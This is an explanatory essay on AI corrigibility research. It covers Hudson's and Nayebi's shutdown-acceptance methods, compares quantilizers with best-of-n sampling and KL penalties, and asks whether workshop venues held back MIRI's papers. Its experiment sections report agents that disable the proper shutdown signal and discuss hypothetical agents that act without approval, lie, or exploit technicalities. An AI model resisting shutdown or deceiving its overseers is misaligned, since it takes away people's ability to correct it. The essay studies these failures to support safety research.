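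For agents that build other agents, Hudson adds a penalty for building any that aren't corrigible. The original agent can also reject corrections to all its descendants. This keeps the penalty small, because an obedient subagent is then nearly as useful to the original agent as a disobedient one. But the designers must know which actions create incorrigible agents, and the agent will accept losses up to the size of the penalty to avoid it on a technicality. Soares and colleagues had objected to penalties for a similar reason.

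Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. Only one tile's signal came from the proper authority, and the agent could disable either tile with a button. The table gives the share of 64 training runs in which the agent accepted the proper shutdown.

| Agent | Both tiles working at the start | Only the proper tile working |
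|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 92% |
| Ordinary agent | 6% | 8% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 9% |
| Unable to reject shutdown | 0% | 2% |

Since the tiles sent a signal only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted almost every proper shutdown. Agents that couldn't reject shutdown instead disabled the proper tile in 63% of runs when both tiles worked and 80% when only one worked. This supports Hudson's idea that giving an agent a veto can be safer than withholding one.

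In the other world, an agent collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit could trigger a change to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the change about 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted it about 5% of the time. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so almost as often as transformed agents when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% of the time when it was scarce.

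These are tiny environments, and Hudson has not yet tried the method on language models. A developer using the method would have to build a machine with a working veto over its own correction and trust the training to stop it from using that veto. If the training went wrong, the veto would make things worse.

### Nayebi's five utilities

Aran Nayebi, of Carnegie Mellon University, presented his answer at AAAI's Machine Ethics workshop in Singapore on 27 January 2026, eleven years after the workshop in Austin. CEUR-WS published it a week later, and a longer version online contains nearly all the proofs. Nayebi also had a paper at that year's main conference, which his reference list describes as an oral presentation in the special track on AI alignment. It examines how hard alignment becomes when there are too many objectives, and he uses it to argue for a small set of values.

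Nayebi claims "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". He restates the five conditions from "Corrigibility" and begins with an impossibility result. An agent that maximizes a single stream of reward can't meet all five in every world that contains an off switch, a way to tamper with the reward, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. He therefore gives the agent five separate utilities, in order of importance:

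1. Deference is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts alone or shuts itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the off switch works as well as it would have if the agent had done nothing, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution is a penalty for changing what various other goals could achieve. Nayebi adapts it from AUP, Turner and colleagues' side-effect penalty, for an agent that can't see everything.
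5. Task utility measures how well the agent does its job.

The agent adds these up with weights large enough that a lower item can't outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task utility lies between −1 and 1, the smallest penalty for an irreversible step is 0.1, and the weights are 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1. Acting without approval loses 2 × 100 = 200 and gains at most 142 (100 from truthfulness, 40 from caution and 2 from the task), so the agent waits. A lie loses 100 and gains at most 42. An irreversible step loses at least 4 and gains at most 2.

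Nayebi proves in Theorem 1 that, with suitable weights, the agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and does its task as well as possible within those limits. This holds no matter how information is divided between the agent and the human. In "The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" (AAAI 2025), by contrast, giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait. This doesn't happen with Nayebi's agent because it gets a direct reward for waiting.

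Giving deference the largest weight also makes Nayebi's theorem less surprising, since the agent defers because of that weight. In the original off-switch game, the agent defers because it expects to learn something from the human's choice. The result is useful to a designer who can write all five utilities correctly, but much of the original difficulty is in writing them. A weighted sum is also a single number, so having five utilities can't by itself avoid the impossibility result. Avoiding it must depend on what the utilities measure and on the agent being unable to gain by changing them.

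The agent's ordinary goal also has lower priority than it did in 2015. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that maximizes its normal utility function in all other respects, which conflicted with building obedient successors. Nayebi's agent pursues its task only after satisfying the other four utilities, and it must ask before it acts. This removes the conflict, but a person must be available to approve a great many actions.

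Nayebi then allows for errors in learning the utilities and in planning. In the example, if planning is perfect and the designer wants at most a 1% chance of failure, the learned total must be within about 0.005 of the correct one. The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to stay within its limit in every possible history. This is much stricter, because a system can be accurate on average but badly wrong in the rare situations that a maximizer would look for.

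Theorem 3 covers many rounds and includes agents that create other agents. These subagents are corrigible by assumption, because creating one copies the five utilities into it. The theorem also requires an extremely short-sighted agent. Every safety margin must be larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is the largest total the weights allow and γ is the discount factor. The discount factor is how much the agent values a reward next round relative to the same reward now. The margin for caution is always smaller than the weight on caution, and the required order of the weights makes B more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1. In the example, B is 251 and the smallest margin is 2, so γ must be below about 0.004.

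The agent is short-sighted because one that cared more about the future might act without approval once to secure many later rounds of reward for waiting. Still, an agent that values a reward two rounds away at less than a hundredth of the same reward now is a poor model of one that carries out long projects. Hudson's agent is also short-sighted, but its reward for each choice includes a prediction of the long-term results.

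Nayebi shows that corrigibility alone doesn't make an agent beneficial, because an agent can defer to someone who approves terrible plans. He uses Carey and Everitt's conditions to show that a person who always stops harmful actions is better off in a single round. Over many rounds, his guarantee is informative only if the agent's worst expected task utility is at least as high as the best possible utility of a single step. Few real tasks would meet that condition.

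Finally, Nayebi considers an agent whose utilities somebody has overwritten. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever misbehave, because the program might run some unrelated calculation and misbehave only if the calculation finishes. Nayebi says a randomized check over a limited number of steps can be efficient. But he defines a safe agent as one with zero chance of misbehaving in those steps, and sampling alone can't distinguish a zero chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

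### One word for several aims

Hudson and Nayebi both start from the five conditions, but neither relies on the theorems that Soares and colleagues proved. Holtman, who has also written about the problem, considers the conditions the 2015 paper's main historical contribution and describes what follows as a failed attempt to meet them. That seems right, although later authors learned from the failures which cases to check.

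The word "corrigibility" now covers aims that the 2015 paper distinguished. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that has its own goal but tolerates correction. Carey and Everitt set a broader requirement, that the agent follow a human overseer's instructions without improperly influencing them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, goes further and proposes an AI that, as Robert Wiblin describes it in a podcast introduction, has no views about how the world should be and defers entirely to its operators. Wiblin adds that no AI company is working on this.

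These aims can conflict. The 2015 agent is supposed to maximize its normal utility function until someone presses its shutdown button, while Harms's AI would have no such function. So two people can agree that AI should be corrigible but disagree about whether it should have goals of its own. A company that says its models accept correction may mean much less than either person wants.

### Best-of-n sampling and the KL penalty

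Developers of language models often use best-of-n sampling, which means generating n responses to a prompt and keeping the one that scores highest. This is almost the same as the approximate quantilizer described earlier, and it keeps Taylor's guarantee because no response can become more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample.

Best-of-10 sampling and a true 0.1-quantilizer both make the riskiest response at most ten times as likely as it is under the original model, but the quantilizer's choices rank higher on average. It picks evenly from the top tenth of what the original model would produce, so its average choice ranks above 95% of those responses. The average for best-of-10 is about 91%, because sometimes all ten samples are poor and the method still has to keep one.

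Another common method trains the model to score well while penalizing it for drifting from the original model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If γ(a) is the original probability of a response and S(a) is its new probability, the divergence is the average of log(S(a)/γ(a)) over the new model's responses. If U(a) is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to γ(a) × exp(U(a)/β).

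This method resembles quantilizing in that both start from a trusted distribution and favour its better options. They differ in that the KL penalty limits the average change in probability on a logarithmic scale, while a quantilizer limits the largest change. In the earlier stock-market example, a human trader has a 0.01% chance of engineering a crash. The table shows the chance of a crash under each method when a crash scores 100, and when worse scoring raises that to 200.

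| Rule | Crash scores 100 | Crash scores 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Human trader | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| KL penalty with β = 20 | 1.1% | 62% |

The quantilizer and best-of-10 use only the ranking of the options, and the crash was already at the top of that ranking, so raising its score further makes no difference to them. The KL penalty for drift is subtracted from the score itself, so a large enough error in the score can outweigh the penalty.

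Holding the total amount of drift constant doesn't restore the guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3, but another agent with the same divergence could cause a crash nearly a third of the time, because it would hardly change its behaviour in the remaining cases. No other rule gets a higher average score than the KL method for the same divergence, but whether that is the right standard depends on how bad the rare mistakes are.

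The resemblance is also weak evidence of Taylor's influence, because researchers in control theory were using KL penalties years before her paper, and picking the best of several attempts is a simple idea that didn't depend on a theorem. Her optimality result is the part of "Quantilizers" that the newer methods haven't replaced. It shows how a designer should use a safe source of actions when they have no information about where the hidden costs are.

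The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* gives the reasoning behind this setting. A teacher may leave some failures out of a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

The assumption about the teacher is doubtful for a language model. Suppose 5% of the original model's answers contain a confident falsehood that human raters can't spot, and raters prefer confident answers. A 0.1-quantilizer could then give a false answer half the time without violating Taylor's bound. Human-written text also includes a lot of fiction, in which machines and criminals do things no designer would want in a base distribution.

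Sampling makes a usable quantilizer when q is fairly large, but training one is harder. A developer could keep the best tenth of the samples and train the model to imitate them, roughly as Carey did in 2019. The network may then make some rare response more than ten times as likely as it was originally, because ordinary imitation training doesn't enforce the quantilizer's limit. Repeating the process also loosens that limit. Even three perfect rounds amount to a 0.001-quantilizer, which can make a harmful response a thousand times as likely.

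In a reply to readers of the Forethought newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI calls how to train a quantilizer "an open problem". Proponents instead suggest an AI that gets less utility from each additional gain, so that it prefers a safe payment to a gamble on rebellion. Unlike Taylor's quantilizer, such an AI can be an expected utility maximizer and needs no trusted base distribution. But people would have to train the right attitude to risk into it and make sure that attitude lasted.

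## Did workshop status hold this work back, or was it something else?

"Corrigibility" and "Quantilizers" were workshop papers that never reached a main track, although other papers on the same problems did. Workshop status may have meant that fewer people read the two papers, but MIRI's own choices probably held the work back more. MIRI chose problems that few reviewers worked on, and nothing suggests that it tried hard to get either paper into a main track.

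### The case that workshops held the papers back

For this to be right, three things have to be true:

1. Researchers pay less attention to a paper because it appeared at a workshop.
2. A main track would have accepted these two papers.
3. More attention or tougher reviewing would have improved the work that followed.

In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) found that machine-learning workshop papers had a lower citation rate, while technical reports, which for Raff include preprints, showed no relationship with citation rate. This is odd if prestige is the explanation, since preprints have had no reviewers. Raff wonders whether readers think less of a paper whose final home is a workshop, but he also warns that his sample is biased because he chose many of the papers out of personal interest. Taken literally, his results imply that MIRI should have posted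 "Corrigibility" online and not presented it at the workshop in Austin, which is hard to believe.

Lower citation counts for workshop papers also don't show that the venue is the cause, because workshop papers may be worse on average. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, a 2021 literature review of 109 papers from another area of computer science, reports the best quality scores for journal papers and lower ones for workshop papers.

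A difference in quality alone can produce a large citation gap between main-track and workshop papers. Suppose there are 100 strong papers and 100 weak ones, and that strong papers get 40 citations and weak ones get 10 wherever they appear. If the main track accepts 60 strong papers and 10 weak ones, its papers average about 36 citations. The other 130 papers go to workshops and average about 19.

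Average citation counts are a poor guide to a single paper. *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature* (2020) reports an average of 45 citations per paper but a median of only 12, because a few very popular papers raise the average. A paper that names a new problem could easily be cited far more or far less than is typical of its venue.

The second premise is harder to test, because there is no public record that anybody submitted either paper to a main track. A rejected submission would probably not appear in public records, since AAAI doesn't publish the papers it rejects. Neither paper is on *Revisions*, MIRI's list of papers it edited substantially after release, so there is also no sign that anybody prepared a stronger version for another venue. However, MIRI describes the list as incomplete.

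MIRI received reviews from IJCAI before September 2016. In an email he published in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) expected other outside reviewers to react as IJCAI's had. He thought most would find the paper well written and the mathematics correct, but wouldn't see what problem it addressed or whether the mathematics had been hard to do. He doesn't name the paper sent to IJCAI, and it may have gone to a workshop there. Still, "Corrigibility" addresses an unfamiliar problem and its proofs are very easy, so main-track reviewers might well have reacted the same way.

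They might also have accepted it, because reviewing is noisy. NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of its 9,122 submissions in 2021. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), authors with one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time. *Position* (2025) lists well-known papers that reviewers turned down, including the one that introduced knowledge distillation, a method for training a small network to copy a large one. NeurIPS rejected that paper in 2014, so Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. A workshop paper can therefore find readers if people have a use for it, although having Hinton as first author probably helped this one.

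Nobody seems to have measured how often machine-learning workshop papers later reach a conference or journal. The nearest figures concern papers that the main track rejected. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) followed up the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS turned down in 2014:

| What happened to the paper | Number |
|---|---|
| Published in another venue | 427 |
| Found only as a preprint | 177 |
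| Found online without a venue | 76 |
| Not found | 584 |

About a third of the rejected papers appeared somewhere else. AAAI took 72 of them, more than any other venue, and its deadline was six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions. One rejected paper now has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. But all these papers were written for a main track, so the share of workshop papers that later appear elsewhere could be much lower.

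Some evidence supports the third premise. An expert who reviewed a MIRI preprint on learning from delayed feedback found gaps in its main proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, a coauthor, posted clarifications. Tougher reviewing might also have caught the overstated theorem in Carey's quantilizer paper. It would have helped "Corrigibility" less, because the proofs in that paper are short enough for any reader to check. A few reviewers with a deadline couldn't have settled the paper's open question, which was whether its five conditions were the right ones.

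### What the workshops added

Workshops may instead have helped, because they gave a small non-profit outside the universities a citable record, some reviewers and an audience. Later authors cite both papers by their workshops, but researchers also cite papers that never had a venue. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) introduced the term "inner alignment" and became a standard reference in AI safety, although MIRI lists only preprint versions of it. "Corrigibility" was online three months before the Austin workshop, so people could have cited it without a workshop.

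Work published at a small venue is also easy to miss. In 2016, a reviewer advising a funder on MIRI's research declined to count a central idea of another MIRI paper as a contribution, saying it hadn't yet appeared in peer-reviewed work. Soares replied that it had, at a 2014 conference on AGI. The reviewer presumably knew MIRI's research better than most people did.

One MIRI paper did move from a workshop to a more prestigious venue. Nate Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein presented "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on how an ideal agent should make decisions, at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in March 2017. They revised it for *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2019, with Levinstein now the first author. This is roughly the path that supporters of workshops hope papers will take. However, philosophers mostly publish in journals, so they don't attach the same stigma to a workshop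 paper. The paper also deals with puzzles that philosophers had argued about for decades. "The Value Learning Problem", another paper by Soares, followed a path more like that of "Corrigibility". He released it as a technical report in January 2015 and presented a revised version at an IJCAI ethics workshop in 2016, and a book on AI safety reprinted it in 2018.

There is very little evidence that workshop audiences improved the two AAAI papers. Taylor had posted her optimality result on a forum months before she went to Phoenix, and the one detailed account of the Austin workshop reports no discussion of corrigibility. SafeAI's organizers hoped to give safety research a venue, and they did, but it's harder to show that appearing there changed what anyone did next.

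### Problems that few reviewers shared

MIRI chose its problems partly because other people weren't working on them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, limited their research agenda to problems that were "uncrowded" and that ordinary AI research might never solve. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community was already studying it. This was a sensible approach for a small group, but conference reviewers come from ordinary AI research and would have little reason to care about the problems MIRI chose.

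Soares wrote in 2016 that such problems were "often an awkward fit for academia". He hoped that some deep problems were easy and remained unsolved only because the standard methods didn't suit them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares published with his comments. Using the off switch as his example, he wrote that Armstrong's original version of utility indifference had failed completely but was still a lot of progress compared with joking about how dangerous it might be to hold the switch. He expected the best safety ideas to have cores simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, so that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If a MIRI result needed a difficult proof, he took this as a sign that the researchers were still confused.

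If Yudkowsky is right, competitive reviewing is badly suited to this work, because reviewers give credit for difficulty. His view is also convenient for MIRI, since it gives MIRI a reason to discount bad reviews. The 2016 reviewers complained about more than difficulty. One wanted natural examples in which MIRI's method did better than earlier ones, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness, which an author can fix without making the mathematics harder.

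In November 2018, MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Under the policy in MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), results stay internal unless somebody decides to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Soares, who wrote the post, gave several reasons:

- Better theories of how to direct an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones, and it is hard to tell in advance which results would.
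- Researchers reported that they could think more freely in private, where they didn't have to check every idea for danger first.
- Explaining half-finished ideas takes time, and few outsiders were getting much out of them. Soares compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

He expected substantial drawbacks as well, including less feedback from other scientists and more trouble attracting researchers and money. In a footnote, he complained that AI had no venue where people could report that they had been confused about something and were now a little less so. He also apologized for his own academic papers, which he thought explained poorly what he had been confused about. AAAI's description of its workshops comes close to what he was asking for, so he evidently didn't think the workshops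 provided it.

The policy came too late to explain what MIRI did with either AAAI paper, but it may be one reason MIRI itself wrote so few main-track papers on corrigibility afterwards. Work on quantilizers had stayed informal even before the policy. In its newsletters for April and May 2018, MIRI announced "Quantilal Control for Finite Markov Decision Processes" and "Computing an Exact Quantilal Policy" as "research write-ups", and listed a paper on Goodhart's law separately as a new paper. The write-ups had a standard framework and a method that a computer could run, both of which main-track reviewers like. So a lack of suitable material can't fully explain why this work stayed out of conferences.

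### A funder's own peer review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI, commissioned something like a private peer review of MIRI's research. MIRI sent it five results it considered particularly noteworthy, four of them written up as papers. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided these papers among themselves for review, as did eight outside academics, though one paper got only one outside review. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

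The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving roughly $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

The published reviews help show what the reviewers disliked. "Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, a reasoner that hasn't calculated a distant digit of π should assign a probability of about 1/10 to that digit being 7. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one academic called the paper clear and its theorems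 apparently correct, but saw no reason why the properties it defined were the right ones. The reviewer also pointed out that the algorithm's running time was double-exponential, which makes it useless in practice.

Soares replied that earlier ideal methods couldn't run on any computer, so "doubly exponential" mostly meant "computable", which was progress. Soares and the reviewer were each right by the standards of their own fields. A main-track programme committee would probably have sided with the reviewer.

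The reviewers liked one paper much better. In it, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar described software they had written that lets a theorem prover reason about its own proofs to a limited depth. They had already published it at a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving. The outside reviewer found it exceptionally well written and estimated that only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. Soares had given it a 10% chance of a good outside review, so he misjudged what outsiders would like, at least in this case. If MIRI's researchers were equally pessimistic when they chose where to send their papers, they may have held back some that would have been accepted.

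But technical quality didn't guarantee relevance to safety. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the theorem-proving paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. As Soares remembered it, the paper didn't mention the AI motivation at all. MIRI could evidently get into a competitive venue by solving a problem that specialists recognized, but specialists who read the paper had no particular reason to learn about AI safety.

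The review is only indirect evidence about the two AAAI papers, because neither was among the five results. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent work and for a selection that favoured newer staff. All five results were also about reliable reasoning, while the agenda dealt with correctable agents under a separate heading. The four advisers weren't neutral, because they had all just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda much closer to existing machine learning. But the outside academics, who had no such agenda to defend, had similar doubts.

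The review does show a drawback of staying away from competitive venues. A funder that couldn't rely on the usual signals of quality had to spend months creating its own. The damage doesn't seem to have lasted, since Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

### Conceptual papers that went elsewhere

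If workshop status held this work back, otherwise similar papers in competitive venues should have done better, but such papers are hard to find.

| Work | Where it appeared | Established problem it addressed | What it had besides definitions and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Corrigibility" | AAAI workshop, 2015 | None | Nothing |
| "Quantilizers" | AAAI workshop, 2016 | Satisficing, loosely | A rule for choosing actions |
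| "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" | NeurIPS 2016 | Learning a person's goals from behaviour | An approximate algorithm and a simulation |
| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | UAI 2016 | A puzzle in game theory | Nothing |
| "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" | IJCAI 2017 | Learning from rewards | Simulations |
| The two write-ups on quantilal control | Online, 2018 | Planning in Markov decision processes | A way to compute the policy |

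The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the obvious rival to "Corrigibility", because it led directly to the off-switch game. It came from Berkeley, and Stuart Russell, one of its four authors, had helped to found the study of inverse reinforcement learning. It reduced its new game to a type of planning problem that reviewers already knew, and showed that a person who wants to teach a robot shouldn't simply do the task as well as possible. Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped write the corrupted-reward paper. That paper used Taylor's rule for its best results, so a version of quantilizing reached IJCAI about 18 months after the Phoenix workshop, in a paper by other people.

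Senior co-authors can help even when reviewers don't see their names, because they know how to present an unfamiliar idea to that audience. Because an algorithm, an experiment, a known problem and famous colleagues could all have helped, nobody can say how much the venue itself contributed.

The UAI paper, which Taylor wrote with Jan Leike and Benja Fallenstein in the same year that she presented "Quantilizers", allows a closer comparison. It solved a problem game theorists already knew, and it did so without an experiment. When two players try to learn each other's strategies, each needs to start out giving some probability to what the other will really do. It is hard to find a large set of strategies for which this works when both players respond as well as they can. Soares thought outside reviewers had at least a 40% chance of calling the paper good, which was higher than for any other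 paper he made a forecast about. Taylor could clearly write for a competitive venue, so her choice of a workshop for "Quantilizers" looks more like a judgement about that paper than a sign that she had no other option. Armstrong, who co-wrote "Corrigibility", also had a paper at UAI that year. Both cases suggest that a recognized problem matters more than an experiment, though two papers are very little to go on.

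"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has only ever been a preprint, yet Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, include it among papers that changed the direction of machine learning. This makes the venue look even less important. They found that such papers usually gave other researchers something to build on, test or dispute, such as a benchmark proposal or a toy implementation. "Corrigibility" did this to some extent with its five conditions, which later authors still use as a test. "Quantilizers" gave researchers a rule and a bound, but no base distribution to try them on.

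NeurIPS and ICML now have tracks for papers that argue for a position. Three quarters of the submissions that Yang and colleagues audited criticize an existing benchmark, evaluation or method, so a paper that poses a new problem, as "Corrigibility" did, would still be unusual there.

### Why a few cases can't settle it

To know how the workshop affected "Corrigibility", we would need to know how the same paper would have fared at AAAI's main conference. All the comparisons above instead use different papers, by different people, on different problems.

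The way researchers find cases makes this worse. The histories of side-effect penalties and power-seeking are easy to trace because a successful later paper cites an earlier one. Workshop papers that no successful paper built on leave no such trail, and most papers in the Austin and Phoenix proceedings appear in none of these histories. If a main-track paper had a 10% chance of leading to an important successor, and presenting it at a workshop instead cut this to 5%, about ten out of 200 workshop papers would still have important successors. Someone who looked only at those ten could not tell that workshops had halved the rate. The comparison by Yang and colleagues has the same weakness, because they chose their group of influential papers after the papers had become influential.

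Authors also choose their venues. If they send their most finished work to main tracks and their least finished to workshops, the workshop papers will do worse even if readers ignore the venue. The bias can also run the other way. MIRI may have sent some of its most original ideas to workshops because those ideas had no established audience, and a very original idea has a better chance of starting a new line of research.

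A fair test would take papers that narrowly missed a main track and went to workshops almost unchanged, and compare their later citations and follow-up work with those of papers that barely got in. Luck decides many cases near the cutoff, and there is good evidence of how much it matters because NeurIPS has twice had separate committees judge the same submissions. However, theoretical papers about ideal agents are so rare that even a conference with 9,000 submissions might have only a handful of borderline cases a year.
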